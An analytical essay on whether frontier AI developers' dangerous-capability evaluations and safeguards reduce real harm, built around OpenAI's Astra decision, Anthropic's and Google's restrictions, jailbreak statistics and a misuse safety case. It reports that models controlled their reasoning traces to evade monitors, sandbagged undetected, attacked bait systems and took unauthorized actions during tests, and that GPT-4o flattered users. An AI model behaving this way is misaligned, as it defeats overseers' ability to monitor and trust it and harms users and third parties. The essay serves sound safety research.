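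In a similar footnote to its earlier policies, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The February 2026 version applies the same reasoning to pauses. Axios quotes Anthropic's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on without them. In its February 2025 framework, Google also said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

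The case for such clauses depends on displacement, meaning that a rival model removes the benefit of a company's own safeguards. If displacement is complete, a company that relaxes its safeguards does no additional harm. But it may be only partial. In the invented example, a weaker rival model took away 27% of the benefit, so a company that then dropped its safeguards would give up the other 73%.

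The clause also leaves the judgement to the company that stands to gain from it. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival helps a little. If every developer kept to that condition, none could adopt weaker safeguards than the others. But a single careless developer without such a rule could let the others weaken their safeguards to just above its level. The requirement to announce the change may be more useful, because outsiders could then dispute it.

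### OpenAI and Astra

Astra is the best example of how a capability result can change a company's plans, because OpenAI published several dated accounts. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face complicates these accounts. It involved other OpenAI models and happened a few weeks before OpenAI announced its worrying results for Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
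| After the July break-in | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed them to resume in stages | Break-in |
| After the July break-in | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks | Mainly the break-in |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability, and paused work on Astra that lacked stricter controls | Evaluation |
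| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer | New security and safety requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions | Evaluation |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient |

OpenAI's staff had reached their conclusion on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of testing and expert advice. The company acted without waiting to be sure. "Cannot rule out" is a low bar for action, like a low treatment threshold in medicine. With the invented figures for holding back a model, it was worth acting if the chance of danger was above 6.7%, so a company that thought the chance was 30% should act at once. Waiting for proof would have let unprotected work continue until 1 September, 25 days later.

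The two-week pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause followed the break-in and was meant to secure the systems used for training.

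The order of events also suggests that the break-in started the slowdown in testing. Axios reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier in the week of 7 August that the company was slowing down its testing while it improved security. That slowdown had begun before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, so the evaluation probably just lengthened and tightened it.

One change can be traced more clearly to the evaluation. After the break-in, OpenAI required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Once it decided that Astra might be Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The evaluation led only to this extension, since the rest of the monitoring would have happened anyway. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20%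 to the computing cost of the work it covers.

Over the next few weeks, OpenAI tried to settle whether Astra was Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and it separately went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system.

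This is better confirmation than a higher score on the first test, because it came close to the ability named in the threshold. It also shows how a benchmark can stop being useful, since a perfect score can't measure how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

OpenAI then decided to give most people access to the model but not to all of its abilities. It trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests than its predecessor and to resist bait meant to make it attack surrounding systems. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The company accepted that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

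Twenty-seven days passed between the first announcement and the release. We can't attribute all of that delay to the evaluation, because some training had already stopped after the break-in. We also don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the system card (the safety document published with a release), describes a different result that did not delay the launch. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

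OpenAI responded by continuing to investigate. It had some reasons to go ahead with the release. The model evaded monitors mostly when told to, it broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, the fall in monitorability weakened one of the protections the release relied on. The Critical level in cybersecurity has a defined response and the fall in monitorability apparently had none, which may partly explain why the cybersecurity result delayed work and the monitorability result did not.

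### Other cases where a capability result came first

Anthropic followed the same logic as OpenAI when it turned on stronger protections in May 2025. It was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In one of its trials, people who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. The protections, called ASL-3, included programs called classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, as well as more than 100 controls to prevent theft of the model's weights.

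Anthropic did not carry out this response completely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in an August 2026 risk report. A record of the decision alone would not have shown this gap, just as Fryback and Thornbury's ladder has no level for whether a patient received the planned treatment.

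*The Deferral Trap*, an essay published by the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic released a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer the model to the public. Results showing the model's skill at cyberattacks had convinced the company that a broad release would be irresponsible. It gave the model to selected technology partners instead, so that they had time to repair their systems before attackers had similar capabilities. In June it released a version with more protections.

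An unreleased model doesn't necessarily reflect a safety decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another model that Anthropic uses heavily internally for coding and generating data but has no plans to release. The reported statement about it gives no safety reason. Withholding a model from customers also does little about accidents inside the company if hundreds of employees use it.

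Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon out of concern about the model's abilities, while its safeguards were still unfinished. On 30 September 2026, Google gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep it away from hackers. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Google's chief AI architect as saying that releasing abilities at this level safely "requires a phased approach". Google also gave the American government early access. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that paying subscribers would get the model once Google was convinced it was robust enough.

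Google started with a small group because of what the model could do, and tests of the safeguards were to determine when the group could grow. But neither report mentions a specific score or threshold that triggered the restriction, so this case is weaker evidence than Astra that an evaluation changed a decision. Google may have planned a gradual release before it saw any results. Anthropic had released a model gradually months earlier, and cautious launches had become normal for models with strong cyber skills.

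### When tests of the safeguards fall short

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a delay with a different cause. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his statement that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic already expected the models to need good classifiers, and the tests that mattered were those that found the classifiers were not good enough.

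A developer that measures only how dangerous a model is usually responds by adding whatever safeguards it has ready. Testing those safeguards is also useful because it can expose failures before anyone outside the company depends on them. A medical equivalent would be finding out that a hospital's stock of a drug had expired, which no scan of the patient could show.

Reports disagree about which delay lasted six weeks. CyberScoop says it was the delay to the public release. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says it was the delay to pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for the company's next model. Lotz is more likely to be right, because the passage about classifiers that CyberScoop quotes doesn't include a length. According to Lotz, Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's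 alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

The company may have made at least two separate decisions. It held up the release of finished models because classifiers were weak, and it delayed training the next model as a precaution. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay in training. He also described a third decision, to limit internal use of a frontier model while staff continued to test it and strengthened their monitoring.

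Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That makes it more convincing than a promise that requires no sacrifice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that stopping AI development would be neither possible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to build it safely. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on pace, which would make some of these decisions depend less on the company.

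### When an accident prompted the pause

After its models entered real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own.

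These pauses followed incidents during evaluations but were not responses to evaluation scores. The tests had caused the damage, so it would be odd to credit them with prompting caution.

The pauses also stopped testing for a while. A developer that keeps training a model during such a pause may learn less about a danger just as the danger grows. Pausing training too reduces this problem, because the model does not gain new abilities while nobody is measuring them.

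Governments can also force a response. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the US government briefly made Anthropic suspend access to its publicly released Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models in June 2026, and later set up a voluntary process for vetting powerful models before release. The adviser to ControlAI knew of no case in which an outside evaluation had forced a company to restrict a model. The suspension may not be an exception, because the government may have acted for other reasons.

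### GPT-4o: a warning that OpenAI overrode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains what went wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them. It validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which OpenAI recognised as a risk to their mental health.

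The update had passed OpenAI's usual automated tests. In A/B tests, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, users seemed to like the new version. But some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy specifically, so it had no score to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

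OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI changed its mind because of how the model behaved with the public, after a warning from testers had failed to persuade it.

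The A/B tests were a poor guide because people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI believes the sycophancy came partly from a reward it had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests then measured much the same thing as the new reward, so the company took users' approval of a product that had learned to please them as a sign that the update was good.

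The GPT-4o case is a useful comparison, although nobody was testing for a dangerous ability and no threshold applied. In the Astra case, OpenAI had written down years earlier what a Critical result would require. With GPT-4o, the people making the decision had to weigh a vague complaint against encouraging figures shortly before a launch, with no rule about which should take priority. Afterwards, OpenAI made a looser kind of if-then commitment, promising to treat problems of behaviour as reasons to block a launch even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

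A threshold would not necessarily have solved the problem. Testers' impressions are often wrong, and a company that stopped a release every time testers had doubts would release very little. The testers in this case were right, but OpenAI did not say how often similar doubts had turned out to be wrong.

### How far to trust the published cases

Nearly all of these accounts come from the companies themselves, which have more reason to publicize a response to a warning than a decision to ignore one. We know about the GPT-4o testers because millions of people could see the result. If managers overruled testers who objected to a subtler problem, outsiders might never hear about it.

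Published cases could greatly overstate how often developers act on worrying results. Suppose developers get 20 such results, act on 8, and publish those 8 along with 1 of the 12 they ignored. An outsider would see 9 cases and conclude that developers act 89% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Using 40% instead of 89% in the formula for the share of harm averted, with the other invented figures unchanged, lowers the result from about 19% to about 9%. We can't estimate the real rate from the public cases, because nobody outside the companies knows how many worrying results there have been.

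The companies also decide what counts as a worrying result. OpenAI judged that Astra was Critical, designed the safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model two days after saying so. It had planned to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing the model's abilities, but it still made the decision itself. GovAI's point about Anthropic's old policy applies here too, since a burdensome response gives a company a reason not to find that its model has crossed the line. OpenAI did declare the Critical level despite the burden, so this incentive doesn't always determine the outcome.

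Alarming announcements can also serve as advertising, as Leicht observed. Delays that take weeks of work and large amounts of computing power are harder to explain that way. But a company might have spent some of that time on improvements it needed for commercial reasons, such as protecting its model weights from competitors.

A fairer test would follow every model a company evaluates, including those it never announces, and record what the evaluators recommended before managers decided. Researchers register medical trials in advance for a similar reason, so that they can't quietly drop the ones with unwelcome results. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside the company with access like employees have. These evaluators could see warnings that nobody acted on and, if they were free to do so, report them.

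## Do the safeguards that follow reduce harm?

Developers have good evidence that their safeguards are getting harder to bypass in tests, some evidence about how well they work in use, and very little about whether fewer people come to harm. Only the last kind corresponds to patients' outcomes in medicine. In the LOOP trial, detection and treatment went largely as planned, but strokes did not fall significantly. Similarly, a safeguard can block most of the requests it was built to block while attackers do as much damage as before.

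### Scores in tests

While preparing to release Astra, OpenAI tested it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of cyber jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a trick, often a way of wording a request, that gets a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. How much this helps depends on how often an attacker can try. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once against Astra and a 99.5% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The average number of attempts needed would rise from about 2 to 12. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that works once can often be used again. But the risk still grows with repeated attempts, so a developer also needs to notice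 repeated failures. OpenAI says the 91.5% measures the model's own training to refuse, and it also uses classifiers and monitors high-risk accounts more closely.

OpenAI based another test on the break-in at Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents had been running at the time, and added surrounding systems as bait that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the bait in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI told the models to develop exploits and ran the tests without the safeguards it uses in its products, so the results reflect what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI notes that they do not show how often either model would misbehave in ordinary use.

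The result is encouraging, but zero attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI had also concentrated Astra's training on respecting security restrictions, which is close to what the test measured. A model might do well on this test and still take a dangerous shortcut in a situation less like its training. It might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested.

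After testing them retrospectively, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, the company already had an adequate treatment but was not applying it to the models that needed it.

### Safeguards against expert testers

The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found weaknesses in every system they examined, but some models now take much longer to break. In the clearest example, experts took 40 times as long to find a biological misuse jailbreak for one model as for another released six months earlier.

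The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a change from "minutes to several hours" as a roughly 40-fold improvement between generations of models. This claim is too broad, because the Institute's own figure compares two models on one category of request, and protection varies between companies.

Several hours may be a small obstacle to someone prepared to spend months on an attack, and a novice who finds a working jailbreak online needs no skill. But the testers were experts, and a novice without a ready-made jailbreak might take far longer or give up. The Institute's figure is therefore good evidence that safeguards have improved, but it doesn't measure how many attackers they stop.

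Independent evidence of this kind may become scarcer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Institute also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its own tests acted against real people in August. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening controls on internet access and starting to monitor evaluations as they ran.

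Attackers are less methodical than expert testers, but they can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that many of them use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome, and that they start a new session and try again if a model refuses (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Improving the newest model does not stop attackers from using older ones that are still available.

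### Testing with and without safeguards

A model that gives no dangerous answers may be refusing to give them or may not know them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should therefore test models with and without safeguards and publish both results. They found that most companies reported only one.

To illustrate, they gave four models harmless chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge, and then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make:

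| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Judging the risk of these models requires both the middle and last columns. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe in the last column, but o1 had much more knowledge, so a successful jailbreak or theft of its weights would have been more serious. The middle column alone doesn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which was far more likely to reveal its knowledge. Bowen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 seemed suitable for controlled release if OpenAI kept its weights secure.

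Doctors face the same problem when they take a patient's blood pressure. If a patient on medication has a normal reading, the drug may be working or the patient may never have needed it. Doctors can tell which only by taking a reading when the patient is off the drug.

These four models are now old, and the study was only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the harmless questions as a substitute. They also chose arbitrary cutoffs for high knowledge (60%) and high compliance (20%).

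### Do the models help novices in the first place?

A safeguard can prevent misuse only if the model would have helped without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices, in a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The investigators randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

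Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI (P = 0.059). The AI group also got further through the procedures, and reached 21 of the 22 recorded steps more often than the other group did. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong materials for the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models.

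This suggests that safeguards on the models of mid-2025 had fairly little to prevent among complete beginners doing practical laboratory work. It is weaker evidence about people with some training, whom Anthropic was worried about when it turned on stronger protections that May, and it cannot show how much the far more capable models of late 2026 would help. Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, so it did not test the practical skills that held people back in the laboratory.

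To measure the safeguards themselves, investigators could randomly assign novices to the internet alone, a model with its safeguards on, or the same model with its safeguards off. They could then calculate:

help from the model = success with safeguards off − success with internet alone

help that safeguards remove = success with safeguards off − success with safeguards on

help that remains = success with safeguards on − success with internet alone

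If the model gave no help with its safeguards off, the safeguards would have no help to remove, however many requests they blocked. Adding a fourth group that uses the best freely available model would test for displacement. If its members did as well as people using the unprotected model, anyone the safeguards blocked could get similar help by switching to the free model.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone and the unprotected model multiplies that by 1.42. By the sample-size formula for medical trials, detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,500 people per group, roughly 20 times as many as in the real trial. If success meant growing cells, detecting a difference as large as the one Hong and colleagues saw would take only about 200 people per group. An easier task makes a trial feasible, but investigators would have to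 assume that a model that helps with the easy task also helps with the dangerous one.

### A safety case as linked evidence

Linked evidence has a counterpart in AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and elsewhere, describes how a hypothetical developer might combine separate findings about its safeguards into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer aims to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm.

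The developer first confirms that the unprotected model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Experts then identify the most plausible route to that harm and write requests that someone following it would make. A red team, a group of people paid to get round the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to those requests. The developer records how many answers they get and how long it takes.

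The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who were constantly locked out would have little time to look for jailbreaks. Another team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's total.

A mathematical model then converts the delay into harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance that an attempt succeeds

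The chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps going. Safeguards lengthen the work, so after a given time the attacker has got less far. With invented numbers, suppose evading the safeguards takes as long as the rest of the work. An attacker who spends six months on a protected model then has the same chance of success as one who spends three months on an unprotected model:

| Time spent | Share of attackers | Success without the model | With the unprotected model | With the protected model |
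|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 12 months | 20% | 4% | 15% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 5.8% | 2.05% |

With 20 attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.22 without the model, 1.16 with the unprotected model and 0.41 with the protected one. The unprotected model adds 0.94 successes a year and the protected model adds 0.19, so the safeguards remove about 80% of the added risk.

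The developer releases the model only if the added risk is below its limit. It keeps testing afterwards, because many more people will then be looking for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, someone discovered a jailbreak that defeated all the safeguards at once. The risk took three months to pass the limit, so a month was enough time to respond.

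Much of this argument rests on judgement or promises:

| Link in the argument | Support for it |
|---|---|
| How long evasion takes | Red team's results |
| Real novices are no better at evasion than the red team | Red team's skill, pay and resources |
| The requests resemble those of real attackers | Experts' judgement |
| The model adds risk only by helping novices along the chosen route | Experts' reading of capability tests |
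| Number of attempts, time spent and harm per success | Experts' estimates |
| The model behaves the same way in tests as in use | Argument that models have no motive to fake, or cannot fake well enough |
| The developer responds in time and keeps the safeguards on | Its own policies |

The last two look weaker than they did when the safety case appeared in May 2025, because models now recognise more often when they are being tested, and Anthropic's classifiers missed its contractors' chats for months.

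The results also depend on the experts' estimates. If there were 40 attempts a year instead of 20, all the expected numbers of successes would double, but the safeguards would still remove 80% of the added risk. The method is therefore better for comparing two sets of safeguards than for deciding whether either is good enough, because that decision depends on how many people will try to cause the harm, which nobody knows. The researchers call it a "toy model" and admit that some of its assumptions are false. They suggest choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms.

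Displacement to other models can also make a safety case easier to make while the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose someone releases an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, that helps attackers as much as the protected model does. Attackers would then expect 0.41 successes a year without the protected model, almost twice as many as before, so the protected model would add nothing. Because a safety case covers only one developer's contribution, measures that work whichever model an attacker uses are also needed. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions one such measure, protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

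The month allowed for a response also limits where the argument applies. A month may be reasonable for harms that take a novice months to cause, but Johnson reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which an AI agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. The safety case leaves such fast-moving threats as an open problem, and they have become common in 2026.

### Harm in the world

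In November 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks carried out with AI. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* advises organisations on how to protect themselves. According to Johnson, the attackers use programs that security specialists designed for testing defences, and combine them with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

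Safeguards fail at a different link in the chain for each of these two sources of AI. An attacker who uses an open model may be an example of displacement, because no company's safeguards apply. An attacker who buys resold access may be using a protected model through someone else's account, which defeats bans and identity checks. Stronger refusals might still stop this attacker, but they cannot affect one who uses an open model.

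The NCSC's report doesn't show that displacement caused the rise. To show that, investigators would need to know that the attackers would have used a protected model if its safeguards had let them. Some may have chosen open models because they are cheap, or because no company can watch what they do. The report also doesn't link the rise to Astra, which came out in the month the rise began.

A rise in attacks does not show that safeguards are useless, since there might have been even more without them. The Camden programme for hospital patients looked like a success until investigators compared it with a control group, and without such a comparison, safeguards that work could look like a failure. The NCSC reported no control group and no count of attacks that safeguards had prevented.

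Even the timing of the rise in attacks is uncertain. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The attacks may have taken time to be detected, or organisations may have become better at recognising AI's role in them.

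*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers exploiting known weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. If that is right, repairing ordinary systems could do more against these attacks than making the most advanced models better at refusing harmful requests.

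Even perfect safeguards on a new closed model may delay attackers by only a few months, because open models have been catching up within months. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Lawfare describes another evaluation in which the open model Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cyber tasks with leading models only one or two months older, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. The delay could be longer if a closed model's developer stays much further ahead on the skills that matter most.

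A developer cannot measure displacement from its own records. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that skilled attackers may deliberately use others. In Anthropic's data, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. The law firm thinks attackers have moved on to more serious uses, but Anthropic's records would show the same drop if they had taken their phishing to another company's model.

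### The cost to legitimate users

Safeguards have side effects, which any estimate of the net harm they avert has to include. A security specialist looking for flaws to repair asks many of the same questions as a criminal looking for flaws to exploit, so safeguards can block legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex might be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the programming interface would stop. Long-running tasks could also trigger false alarms.

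When misuse is rare, false alarms make up a large share of all alarms, as they do in medical screening for a rare disease. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. A safeguard that blocks 91.5% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others stops 915 harmful requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, or about 11 legitimate requests for each harmful one. If 70% of the blocked attackers then succeed with another model, the safeguard prevents only about 275 harmful uses and blocks about 36 legitimate requests for each one it prevents.

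Blocking some legitimate requests to stop harmful ones might be worthwhile if the harmful requests could lead to mass deaths and the legitimate ones were minor questions that users could rephrase. It would not be worthwhile if the legitimate requests came from people defending hospitals and the attackers could easily switch to another tool. How strict a safeguard should be therefore depends on the type of harm and the alternatives open to attackers.

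The research company Artificial Analysis has begun to measure both sides of this trade-off. Its index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, so that a model cannot come top by refusing everything. The index gives more weight to refusals and covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out many difficult cases, such as a request from a security researcher that would be harmful if it came from someone else.

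Restricting access also delays defenders. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how AI can help them harden systems and detect threats. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in November that major technology suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that AI was helping to find and fix them faster. Attackers and defenders who cannot use a new model may both get similar help from an open one a few months later. Safeguards can therefore give defenders an advantage only if developers give them access first, which is the reason for programmes like OpenAI's Daybreak Blue. Small organisations may gain little from such programmes if they lack the staff to apply or to use the model well.

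### What a developer could record

To find out whether its evaluations reduce harm, a developer could start by writing down how it will respond to each possible result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already does this in outline for its two thresholds. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards are enough, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the company recorded each recommendation before its leaders decided, an auditor could later count how often they rejected one.

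The record should also specify how much progress is enough. Amodei said Anthropic might extend its delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop. A more useful commitment would set figures in advance, such as how many hours the classifiers must withstand expert testers and how many legitimate requests they may block.

Developers could then record how long they take to act on a result, including at least the time from the result to the decision and the time from the decision until the safeguard covers everyone it should. OpenAI announced restrictions on Astra less than a day after its staff concluded that it might be Critical. Anthropic also turned on its classifiers promptly, but left out its contractors' chats. If developers recorded only the time to decision, both responses would look quick and the gap in Anthropic's coverage would be missed.

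The speed of a response matters partly because other models catch up. If open models match a new capability after four to seven months, a developer that takes two months to add safeguards loses 29% to 50% of the time in which they could make a difference.

Harm is the hardest thing to record, but staged releases offer a way to do it because some people get a model before others. A developer that chose the order at random could compare organisations that had early access with similar ones still waiting. Suppose 10% of the organisations without access would suffer a serious breach within six months, and access would cut this to 7%. By the standard formula, the developer would need about 1,350 organisations in each group to detect the difference reliably. It could use far fewer if it measured how quickly they repaired known flaws, but it would then have to assume that faster repairs prevent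 breaches.

This design measures the benefit to defenders. It would be much worse at measuring misuse, because an attacker in the early group can harm people anywhere, including in the waiting group. To study misuse, developers would have to pool their records with those of other companies and the investigators who respond to attacks. For each attack, investigators could try to establish which model the attacker used, whether another model had refused first, and how long the attacker took to switch. Seized computers or other companies' logs might contain traces of earlier refusals. A count of attackers who were refused by one model and then succeeded with another would be the first direct estimate of displacement. The count would omit attackers who gave up, so a developer could not work out from records of attacks alone how many its safeguards had stopped.
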